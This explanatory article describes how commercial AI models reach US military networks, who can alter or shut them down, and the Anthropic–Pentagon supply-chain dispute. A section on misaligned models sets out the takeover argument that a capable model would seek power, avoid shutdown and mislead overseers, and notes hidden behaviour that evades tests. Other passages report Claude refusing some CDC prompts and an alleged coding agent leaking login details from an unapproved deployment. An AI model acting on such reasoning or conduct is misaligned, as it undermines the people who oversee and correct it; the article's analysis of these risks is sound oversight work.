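# Commercial AI models in military systems: influence through cloud access and vendor updates without delegated command

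## What command authority is, and how a model can have influence without it

Armed forces get commercial AI models through purchase agreements, cloud access, and contractors' products that contain a model, and they receive new versions as the company trains them. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) signed agreements with several companies that make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Those agreements gave no model the authority to command soldiers or release a weapon, but a model and the companies that supply it may still affect what soldiers do.

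Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on US Navy ships, has an automatic mode in which it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without anyone pulling a trigger. The crew switches that mode on under standing rules, so the gun is already authorized to fire when a missile appears. A language model at a headquarters has no such authorization. It may summarize forty intelligence reports overnight in one page for the officer who decides in the morning which site to strike. If the summary omits a report that the enemy left one of the sites last week, the omission may lead the officer to strike an empty building, entirely on her own authority.

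### Formal command authority

Formal command authority is the right, given by law or orders, to direct forces or release weapons. US joint doctrine, the principles all the services share, treats command as a commander's lawful authority over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment. Under federal law, the chain of command normally runs from the President to the secretary of defense, and then to the commanders of the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region or for a function. A combatant commander cannot delegate all of that authority, but can delegate narrower kinds, such as operational control (organising and employing forces) and tactical control (directing their movements for a particular mission).

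Only people hold command authority. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's order on AI in national security, defines the chain of command as "the properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority, direction and control flow. De facto influence is the ability to change what a military does without holding formal command authority, and it requires no designation.

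Creating new formal authority usually leaves a public record. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters for drones and robots. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the President can create such a command under existing law but must notify Congress within 60 days, and the Senate must confirm the four-star commander. The special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need new legislation. A memo reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) sets 7 January 2027 as the deadline for choosing a commander and notes that, if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." Even then, a named person would be delegating a stated power,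 whereas buying a subscription to a language model involves no comparable step.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Weapons that pick their own targets are an intermediate case between a commander and an office tool. The Pentagon has had a policy on them since Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. Its definitions depend on who chooses the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected.

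The same hardware can fall on either side of that last distinction. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone that can run a whole mission by itself. The chief executive of Anduril, the defence company that makes it, said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage. Autonomy in the directive's sense therefore depends partly on a decision to permit it, so it is closer to a grant of authority than to a technical specification.

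An autonomous weapon normally passes two senior reviews. Before formal development, approval must come from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research chief's place. At the development stage these officials verify that:

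- the design allows commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force";
- the weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area its operators intend, or else stop or ask for further input;
- the design and the plan for using it take account of risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity measures reduce the chance and the consequences of failure;
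- plans exist for realistic testing and for following the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, and lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

The fielding review requires results rather than plans. Testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Operators must be able to understand it and switch it off, someone must be monitoring its data and surroundings for changes, and the full legal review must be complete. An approved weapon must repeat both reviews if its algorithm, mission or set of targets changes substantially. The deputy secretary can waive the process for urgent military need.

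These requirements are flexible. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition, and Just Security cites a 2016 US statement at the United Nations indicating that the vagueness is deliberate, because the right level varies with the situation. Phalanx does not need senior review because the Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed ships or bases from sudden or massed attack, provided they target objects and not people. It still undergoes testing and ordinary acquisition approval. Unlike the language model, it has a specific, bounded permission to fire, whether or not three senior officials have to approve it.

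The 2023 text is the latest known version, though it is a little uncertain whether it still governs. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from June 2026, dates the last update to 2023. On 5 June 2026, the White House ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year thereafter. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security. No news report of a new version had surfaced by early December, but the Pentagon may have issued one without publicity.

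### Why a chat or analysis tool escapes that review

The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous "systems that are not weapon systems", which would include a program that summarises reports. It also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and unarmed vehicles. Connecting the program to a weapon would not necessarily require senior review, because semi-autonomous weapons do not need it. A weapon remains semi-autonomous even if software finds, tracks, identifies and ranks potential targets, as long as an operator decides which ones to engage.

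*Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls for applying the directive's definition more widely. The definition concerns what a system does, yet officials still apply it to the drone or missile that delivers the force. The software that commands the drone can combine sensor feeds, assign targets and set the time of attack, so it could also meet the test of selecting and engaging targets. CSIS would include any agent that can do this without a human operator, whether it is inside a munition or commands one.

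That definition would still exclude the summariser, because the officer does the selecting. But CSIS also includes any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction," which could cover an agent that produces summaries, supply forecasts or maps. Under a scope that broad, three of the Pentagon's most senior officials would have to review such software twice. Just Security more modestly asks the Pentagon to state how it classifies AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders, since the present categories leave this unclear.

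### The parts of a deployed model

A language model consists of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. A server runs the model by loading the weights into the memory of specialised chips, taking in text and computing a reply one fragment at a time. Ordinary use does not change the weights. The model's behaviour changes when someone installs different weights or changes the system around them.

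The developer is the company that trains the model. A cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft, runs the model on its servers for the military, and an integrator, such as Palantir, builds it into a military product. One firm, such as Google, can fill two of these roles, and "vendor" refers to a company in any of them. The software surrounding the weights includes the prompts, data connections, tools, filters and interfaces through which people use the model. In the headquarters example, a data connection determines which forty reports arrive, and a standing instruction from the integrator may limit the summary to a page. Either could have caused the omission without any change to the weights.

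Two kinds of security approval govern where the military may run a commercial AI model. Impact levels are the Pentagon's grades for cloud security. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified data, which the government restricts but does not classify, and level 6 covers secret data. An authorization to operate is an official's written acceptance of the security risk of running a system on a government network. Both approvals address security concerns such as intrusion, access and data protection, and neither certifies that the model's advice is sound.

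Authorization for an AI tool can carry strict conditions, but weapons review is a separate process, so a tool can be fully authorized without a weapons reviewer ever having examined it. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Pentagon software instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. The instruction requires formal cybersecurity approval for AI coding services used in proprietary work, and development teams must record the models and versions they use. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises Hegseth's September 2026 memo on counter-drone equipment. The memo treats operating authority, weapons safety review and legal review as separate requirements, and says non-weapons, such as passive sensors, do not need extensive legal review.

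Nonbinding guidance fills some of the gap. In 2021 the Pentagon circulated six tenets of responsible AI, which include oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The director of a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, says in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets are a memo and not a binding instruction. Her team surveyed officials on ten AI projects, some of them for surveillance and tactical decisions. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate a rate for the department, and some were at an early stage, but the answers suggest that nobody should assume deployed systems will be monitored.

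### Four things that access may allow

Access may expose information to a model or its vendor, because prompts and documents pass through the hosted system. Anyone able to read them there learns what the military is worried about. Contracts can limit this exposure. Under the September software instruction, providers of approved AI coding services must guarantee that they will not share government data and prompts or use them to train outside models. Seeing a plan becomes influence only when someone acts on the knowledge or passes it to an adversary.

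The summariser shapes an officer's judgement by affecting which facts she reads, in what order, and with how much stated confidence. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes a network of AI agents for commanders that the Pentagon announced in June 2026. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision." That assurance covers who decides, but not the information that person is given. An officer who has time to open the original reports is far less exposed to the summariser's influence than one who doesn't.

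A model can also act through tools, which are functions it can call to search a database, send a message, run code or assign a task to another program. Its output then has effects without a person having to copy it into another system. US targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without public disclosure, describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring," according to NDTV. The passage is in a chapter on the future and gives AI no authority today. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

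Finally, a vendor may be able to withhold service by switching the model off, degrading it or declining to renew a contract, and a model may refuse a request. NSPM-11 makes it national policy that no commercial entity should have the capability to disable, degrade or materially modify a system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to ensure this "through contractual clauses or other means." A clause makes a shutdown a breach of contract, while keeping a copy of the weights on government-controlled servers can make a remote shutdown impossible.

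### Misaligned models and takeover scenarios

A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. A model that gets a date wrong is mistaken, not misaligned, and a model that refuses a targeting request because its developer trained it to refuse is doing what the developer intended, even if this is inconvenient for the officer. Misalignment can arise because training rewards behaviour that developers can measure. A model may learn an unintended aim that earns the same reward in training as the intended one but leads to different behaviour in new circumstances. Some of this could be hidden behaviour, which appears only under certain conditions and may not appear in tests.

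In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control that humans did not mean to give them and cannot take back. The usual argument is that most aims are easier to achieve with more resources and harder to achieve after a shutdown, so a sufficiently capable misaligned model would have a reason to gain power and avoid correction, almost whatever its ultimate aim. Armed forces matter here because they hold weapons and secure networks, and because a government would turn to them if it had to shut a system down by force. A model could benefit without firing any weapons, since misleading the people who would respond might be enough.

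For the argument to hold, the model must keep a stable aim across many separate tasks, plan across them and hide the plan from its testers. A summariser that starts afresh with each request and cannot write to any other system has few ways to do this. However, copies of one model may serve hundreds of offices. Because they share the same weights, and therefore the same faults, they could all be biased in the same direction without communicating, and no single officer would be able to notice.

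It is therefore an open question whether cloud access and ongoing vendor updates amount to military power, and whether they would matter more than formally granted command if the model were misaligned. The answers depend on the details of each deployment, starting with how the model got onto the military network.

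## Trace how the model reached the military network

To reconstruct a deployment from public records, a reader needs five facts: who signed the contract, whose servers run the model, whose product it is built into, which network it is on, and who can log in. No single record covers all five. Contract notices and spending databases list the parties and the amounts. Press releases usually name the network and the intended users, and lawsuits occasionally reveal the contract terms. The Pentagon seldom publishes its security approvals, so outsiders mostly have to infer them from the network the model runs on.

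### Four routes

A commercial cloud model needs some of the same approvals whichever route it takes onto the military network. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's shared network, normally grants the cloud service a provisional authorization at a given impact level. An authorizing official at the organisation that wants to use the system then signs the authorization to operate. The routes differ in who sells the model to the military, and therefore in which contract contains the terms.

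In a direct agreement, the military contracts with the developer, and a government agreements officer signs. The developer either runs the model on its own servers, as Google can, or rents approved servers from a cloud host. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office, used its own purchasing authority to buy from four developers this way in the summer of 2025.

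A cloud host can also resell a model. The military then contracts with the host, and the model is one item in a catalogue that also offers storage and databases. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have sold cloud services to the Pentagon since 2022 under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contracts. A contracting officer approves an order for cloud services, and the developer's conditions reach the military only through the host's terms, if at all. The same model can also be sold through several channels at once. For example, an agreement announced on 27 October 2026 lets civilian US agencies buy Claude from Anthropic, from resellers and eventually from the big cloud platforms, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026).

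When a model comes inside an integrator's product, the military contracts with the integrator, which has its own agreement with the developer. Officials may never see that second agreement. These products are easy to overlook if one counts only direct awards to developers. The release announcing four such awards (CDAO, 2025) also mentioned that combatant commands and the Joint Staff already had access to many of the latest models through an Army workspace powered by Ask Sage, a software company. Other staff could use models embedded in data platforms such as Advana and the Maven Smart System.

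Finally, the government can run open weights, which a developer has published for anyone to download. It needs no contract with the developer beyond accepting a licence, though it may have to pay for chips and support. An authorizing official must still accept the risk of running the software. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that this is the most governable arrangement, since "a government that holds the weights commands the capability on its own terms." The developer cannot remotely shut down weights that the government holds, but holding them does not reveal what the developer trained into them, and the government would need its own engineers to maintain them.

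Real deployments mix these routes. Open weights may run on a commercial cloud, and a developer with a direct agreement may also reach the same customer through an integrator, as Anthropic did.

### Claude through Palantir and Amazon

In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's AI platform, running on Amazon's servers in an environment approved for impact level 6. Grogan puts Amazon's investment commitment to Anthropic at $8 billion by that month, so the company hosting the model also had a large financial interest in its success.

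Palantir's existing approval for classified work gave Anthropic a head start. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a New York Times explainer from March, credits the two companies' partnership with putting Claude on classified systems while Google, OpenAI and xAI were still waiting. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Claude was also cleared for top secret work, while ChatGPT was not.

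According to the explainer, the Pentagon separately used Anthropic's technology to analyse imagery and other intelligence data under one of the 2025 agreements. Ending Anthropic's own contract would still have left Claude running inside Palantir's software. The Pentagon therefore had to deal with both routes when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after a dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

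### The agreements of June and July 2025

CDAO made its award to OpenAI in June 2025 and announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 July. Each award was worth up to $200 million. The stated purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model uses tools to act as well as producing text.

OpenAI's award was a prototype other transaction agreement, a kind of contract that is exempt from most federal purchasing rules and lets the military try a technology before buying it in quantity. The other three agreements were also for prototypes. If the original award was competitive and the prototype succeeds, the law allows a follow-on production contract without a new competition, so even a small prototype agreement can give a developer a considerable advantage later.

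The $200 million is a ceiling, the most the government may spend under an agreement, while an obligation is money it has legally committed. The Pentagon's notice of OpenAI's award, which TipRanks reproduces, lists a value of $200,000,000 but an obligation at signing of $1,999,998, or about one per cent. The trade press reported this fairly well. GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* called it a "potential" $200 million and gave the smaller figure. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* warned that the total of $800 million for the four companies assumed that CDAO would exercise every option, "which isn't guaranteed". Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reported that the companies would compete for task orders (individual jobs under the agreements).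 If so, a company could hold an award and get little work from it.

HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, records an amendment that extended the OpenAI agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999. The notice and the database list values for the same agreement that differ a hundredfold. They also list different places of work (the Washington area in the notice, Las Vegas in one field of the database) and different awarding offices. The offices probably differ because the Pentagon later moved CDAO under its research and engineering office. The agreement number, HQ08832590012, is a safer way to match records than the value or the office.

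A much less well-known agreement has the larger recorded obligation. In October 2025, US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations in cyberspace, agreed to pay OpenAI up to $3.5 million for training on an AI platform, and HigherGov lists the full amount as obligated. Public reporting gives no comparable figures for Anthropic, Google or xAI. Spending under the prototype agreements may have grown since these records were made, because later amendments added work that the government has redacted.

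The terms became partly public in September 2026, when The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) described more than 400 pages of documents that the outlet had obtained through a lawsuit. Besides supplying software, all four companies agreed to brief CDAO on its AI strategy, run simulated crises with officials and forecast the risks of coming models. In return, the Pentagon could give them test datasets, plans for adopting AI and briefings on operational missions and threats. A developer's staff could therefore influence what the military wanted from AI, and learn a good deal about the military's problems, before any model reached an analyst. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. The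 documents show what the parties agreed to exchange, but not how much they exchanged.

One of those documents, labelled version P00003 of the agreement, requests OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", but it may be a proposal rather than the agreed contract. A separate page, signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version with that number. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the executed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later and eventually said it was not the final version. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording and the company rejected it. The safest reading is that someone at the Pentagon wanted such a model. Whether OpenAI ever agreed to supply one is unproven, because neither side has released the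 version they say they signed.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon unveiled GenAI.mil in December 2025 as a single website where more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors could use commercial models. Google's Gemini for Government went live first, and Google both developed the model and hosted it in its cloud. Officials said at the time that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

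The original announcement included ChatGPT, Grok and Claude, but none of them was available on the site for most of a year afterwards. OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would be available there, but the Pentagon did not open it to users until 31 August. Grok went live the same day. Claude never did, because of the dispute with Anthropic.

According to the Pentagon's releases, the new models cleared impact level 5, so the site is for unclassified work. The department expected staff to use its version of ChatGPT for long documents in planning, policy, logistics and administration. The site is therefore unlikely to hold secret targeting intelligence, but unclassified work can still matter a great deal, since a supply plan may determine which units can move.

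Reported user numbers have risen quickly:

- about 80,000 at launch, according to Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*;
- more than 1.3 million people who had used the site in its first five months, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026);
- 1.5 million in June;
- almost 1.7 million at the start of July, in Kelley (2026), *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*;
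- more than two million in a single week, as reported on 24 September by Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

These figures do not all measure the same thing. The May figure counts everyone who had ever used the site. In June, Constantin called the 1.5 million "daily users", but *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes them only as workers who use it. Daily use is hard to believe because the Pentagon's May release reported "tens of millions" of prompts from the first 1.3 million people, and even 99 million prompts would be about 76 each over five months, or one every other day. The September figure is more informative because it covers a stated period. If it is accurate, about two thirds of the people eligible to use the site did so that week.

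Some use of the model is compulsory, so heavy use does not show that people rely on its answers. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official says staff must run a product through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. An order like that increases the usage count whether or not the model helps. It also makes the model part of all the work that office produces, though no one has given it any authority.

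It is also unclear how much the site lets a model do. The May release claimed that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, but in September another official complained to Vincent that they couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil, connect other software to it or use it inside an email inbox. The release may have counted chatbots with saved instructions as agents, while the official wanted programs that could act in other systems. Some units have help that others lack. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, from November 2026, describes a Pentagon task force that embeds with units and builds tools on GenAI.mil, Maven and another data platform. The captain who leads the task force said that an agent it built with the Army's 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15.

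### The classified-network agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on networks at impact levels 6 and 7. Level 6 covers secret networks. The Pentagon's published cloud security guide has no level 7, but officials generally use the term for more highly classified networks. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the first announcement listed seven companies and the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later, which is why many reports still give the number as seven. The final list in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* is SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

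The eight companies have different roles, so the list does not imply eight new models. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX develop frontier models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are mainly cloud hosts in this setting, although Microsoft and Amazon also train their own models. NVIDIA is best known for its chips but also publishes open-weight models. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth on 6 July that Reflection, a young developer, had not yet released any model to the public. The list does not show which company's model would run on whose servers, or for which command.

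The financial terms are also unclear. Noury, reporting for Military Times, asked about them and did not get an immediate answer. Warren complained that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing beyond permission for "lawful operational use". She asked for information that the public record largely lacks: the full text of each agreement, whether the eight were identical, how officials choose a model for a given task, and how they compare the accuracy of different models.

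OpenAI's route onto classified networks is better documented than the others because The Intercept obtained an amendment dated 27 February 2026. The amendment allows OpenAI to place its engineers with combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings", where they would help government staff install and use the system. It also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government fully redacted. The released documents on Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet produced their equivalent agreements for classified work, so its absence does not show that their models lack oversight.

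Replacing Claude took months after the announcement. On 8 June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models on classified systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Vincent and other reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved by 10 September, that Palantir's part had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. By early December, there was still no public confirmation that it had. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic was still in force around 20 November, so the October agreement with civilian agencies did not reopen the military route.

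### One chain from developer to analyst

Claude's route through Palantir is the best case to trace in full because it includes all three kinds of vendor. In this example, a hypothetical intelligence analyst at a combatant command uses Maven, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and supporting operations. It is January 2026, before the Pentagon began to replace Claude. The companies in the chain are publicly known, but the government approvals described below are inferred from the general rules because the individual signatures are not public.

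1. Anthropic trains a version of Claude, and its managers approve the release under the company's own policies. They are judging the model for all its customers, of whom the analyst is one.
2. Executives at Anthropic and Palantir approve the terms on which Palantir may offer Claude to the government. The Pentagon is not a party to that agreement.
3. Amazon runs the model on servers for secret data. The Defense Information Systems Agency has approved the cloud service at impact level 6, after examining matters such as isolation from the internet and control over who has access.
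4. Palantir connects Claude to Maven and writes the instructions and data connections around it. A contracting officer has approved the purchase of Palantir's software, and an authorizing official has accepted the security risk of running it on the network.
5. Someone at the command approves an account for the analyst, and a security officer confirms that she has the right clearance and a reason to see the data.
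6. The analyst asks Claude to summarise a set of reports, reads the answer and decides what to use. Her supervisor approves the assessment she writes, perhaps without knowing which sentences began as the model's.

The chain is shorter for Gemini on GenAI.mil. Google both develops and hosts the model, Palantir is not involved, and the network is unclassified. If an open-weight model ran on a government server, steps 2 and 3 could disappear, and the government would be responsible for choosing, installing and maintaining the model.

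### What nobody approved

Many people in that chain approved something, but none of them had to decide whether Claude was accurate enough for this analyst's task. The contracting officer considered price and terms, the authorizing official considered security, and the security officer considered the analyst herself. Anthropic's managers considered the model's general behaviour without seeing her reports. Palantir's engineers and the command may well have tested summaries, but the purchase and security approvals did not depend on the results. No one approved the model as an influence on a particular strike, though the supervisor came closest when he approved a document.

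The Pentagon's office for responsible AI could help fill this gap. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office found only three of the office's ten positions filled in February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were still incomplete. A working council where different parts of the department share advice did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, so it was inactive when CDAO signed all four prototype agreements. The council does not approve purchases, and a meeting might have changed nothing. But officials from four parts of the department told the auditors that more collaboration could have eased problems they had while the council was inactive.

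Security approval is also limited because it covers the data that goes into a system, and a model's answer can be more sensitive than any of its sources. Garrett Lee of Broadcom, which sells security software, gave a hypothetical example at the event MeriTalk covered. An organisation lets a model read maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, and properly protects each of them. Someone then asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days. The answer is a list of weaknesses that no single document contained, and it may now be on a network that was approved without such a list in mind.

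A model can also reach a military network without approval. WIRED's sources allege that an employee of Accenture, a Pentagon contractor, connected a system used by several intelligence agencies to a personal Claude account in 2026. The Geek's *Claude Code мог передать данные доступа к системе Пентагона стороннему сайту*, which relays the report in Russian, says the coding agent worked on the network for two months before anyone discovered it and may have sent login details to an outside website. The system held controlled unclassified information. Accenture rejects the allegations and says an independent investigation found them baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. If the sources are right, only the network's own logs could have shown that the model was there, not a contract notice or press release.

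## Find out who can alter or stop a deployed model

A list of the companies that supplied a model does not reveal which of them can still reach it. In the example of the analyst at a combatant command, Anthropic trained Claude, Amazon ran it and Palantir wrote the instructions around it. One of them might have been able to change her results the next morning, while another had no more access than a stranger. Five questions help to find out:

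- Where do the weights sit? Whoever controls the machine that stores them can delete them or load different ones.
- Who has administrator access? Administrators can start and stop programs, read files and let other people in.
- Who sees the prompts? The system may record every question and answer, and someone decides who can open those records.
- Who can change the filters? A filter checks prompts or answers and may block them. It is often a small model of its own, called a classifier, and a stricter one changes what users receive while the weights stay the same.
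- Who can cut off the service? This might mean closing an account, withdrawing a licence key or switching off a server.

Each question has a contractual answer and a technical one, and they often differ. For example, a host may promise not to read prompts that its administrators could easily open, or a developer may forbid a use that it cannot detect.

### How the answers change with the hosting

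These are the usual answers for four arrangements, though a particular contract or design can change any of them.

| | Public cloud | Government cloud | Network cut off from the internet | Weights held by the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the weights | Servers of the developer or its cloud host | The host's servers, in a region reserved for government | Servers inside the closed network, which a host may own | Government hardware |
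| Administrators | Company staff | The host's screened staff | Cleared staff of the host or the military | Government staff or their contractors |
| Access to prompts | The company, within the limits of its contract | The host, and the developer if the agreement allows it | People inside the network | The government |
| Control of filters | The developer, at any time | Whichever company runs them | Someone inside the network | Government engineers |
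| Power to cut service | The developer or the host, within minutes | The host, sometimes at the developer's request | Someone inside the network | The government |

A public cloud service leaves the developer with the most control. The developer can change the filters overnight, and it can replace the model unless the customer has arranged version pinning, which keeps a named version in use until the customer approves another. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

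The military's version, Claude Gov, has different safeguards from the commercial service. On the commercial service, Anthropic's software can detect, in real time, activity that the company considers harmful, and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the scoring software cannot affect the model's behaviour.

A closed network blocks remote access from outside, but its servers still need administrators, some of whom may work for the cloud host. Weights held by the government are normally safe from a remote shutdown, unless the developer encrypted the copy and kept control of the key, so it helps to ask who controls the keys as well as who runs the servers. In either arrangement, the developer can withhold the next version, but this doesn't affect the one already deployed.

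The customer can also stop a model, often quickly. When President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, the government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave its own organisations 180 days to stop using them.

### The Pentagon's memorandum of 2 March 2026

Most of what the public knows about who can access a military model comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon in the Northern District of California. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon told Anthropic that putting Claude on GenAI.mil would require a clause permitting all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, shortly after Trump's announcement, Hegseth ordered the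 Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

The law at issue in the California case allows the secretary to exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. Refusing to sign a contract does not obviously fit that description, so the designation needed an account of how Anthropic could do harm. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, wrote one in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's order.

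Michael's most serious claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company felt that someone had crossed its red lines. He also warned of "drift", meaning that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. He argued that the Pentagon would depend on a black box controlled by a hostile company, possibly with hidden biases or backdoors (concealed ways into a system). In a declaration to the court on 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

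The memorandum also accused Anthropic of asking for an approval role in operational decisions. Michael later said this referred to a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told officials there that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case, found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Even the requirement Michael described would not have given Anthropic a way to shut the model off. If an officer had ignored it, the Pentagon might have breached its contract, but the servers would have kept running.

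### Ramasamy's declaration

Anthropic answered with sworn evidence from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. He said that once the company supplies the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it has no further role in deploying it and cannot access, alter or shut down the deployed copy or see the prompts. The customer promises to follow Anthropic's usage policy, but Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

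Anthropic made the same case to a federal appeals court in Washington while challenging a second designation under another law. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) quotes declarations that there is "no back door or remote kill switch" and that the company's staff can neither log into a Pentagon system to modify a running model nor operate its classifiers or monitoring software there. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported the filing on 22 April, along with the company's point that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them.

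Ramasamy described what engineers call a static deployment, a fixed copy of a model that changes only when someone replaces it. Ordinary use leaves the weights unchanged, which also answers Michael's worry about drift. Claude's answers may still get worse as the world changes, because its training stays fixed. This happens without any action by Anthropic, and the company cannot speed it up.

Anthropic also cannot make a small correction to Claude, as a software company might to a word processor. According to Ramasamy, it has to train a new model to replace the old one. The cloud provider and the Pentagon test the replacement before anyone approves it for operational use. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with that of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

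The declarations leave Anthropic one opportunity to influence the model. The company acknowledges in its brief that it can affect how its models work for the Pentagon "only prior to operational deployment". That is a large exception, since the model is trained before deployment.

### What Judge Lin found

On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the supply-chain law. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), her accompanying order cancelled the designation and made an earlier injunction permanent. The government's lawyers had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only objection specific to Anthropic was that the Pentagon no longer trusted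 it.

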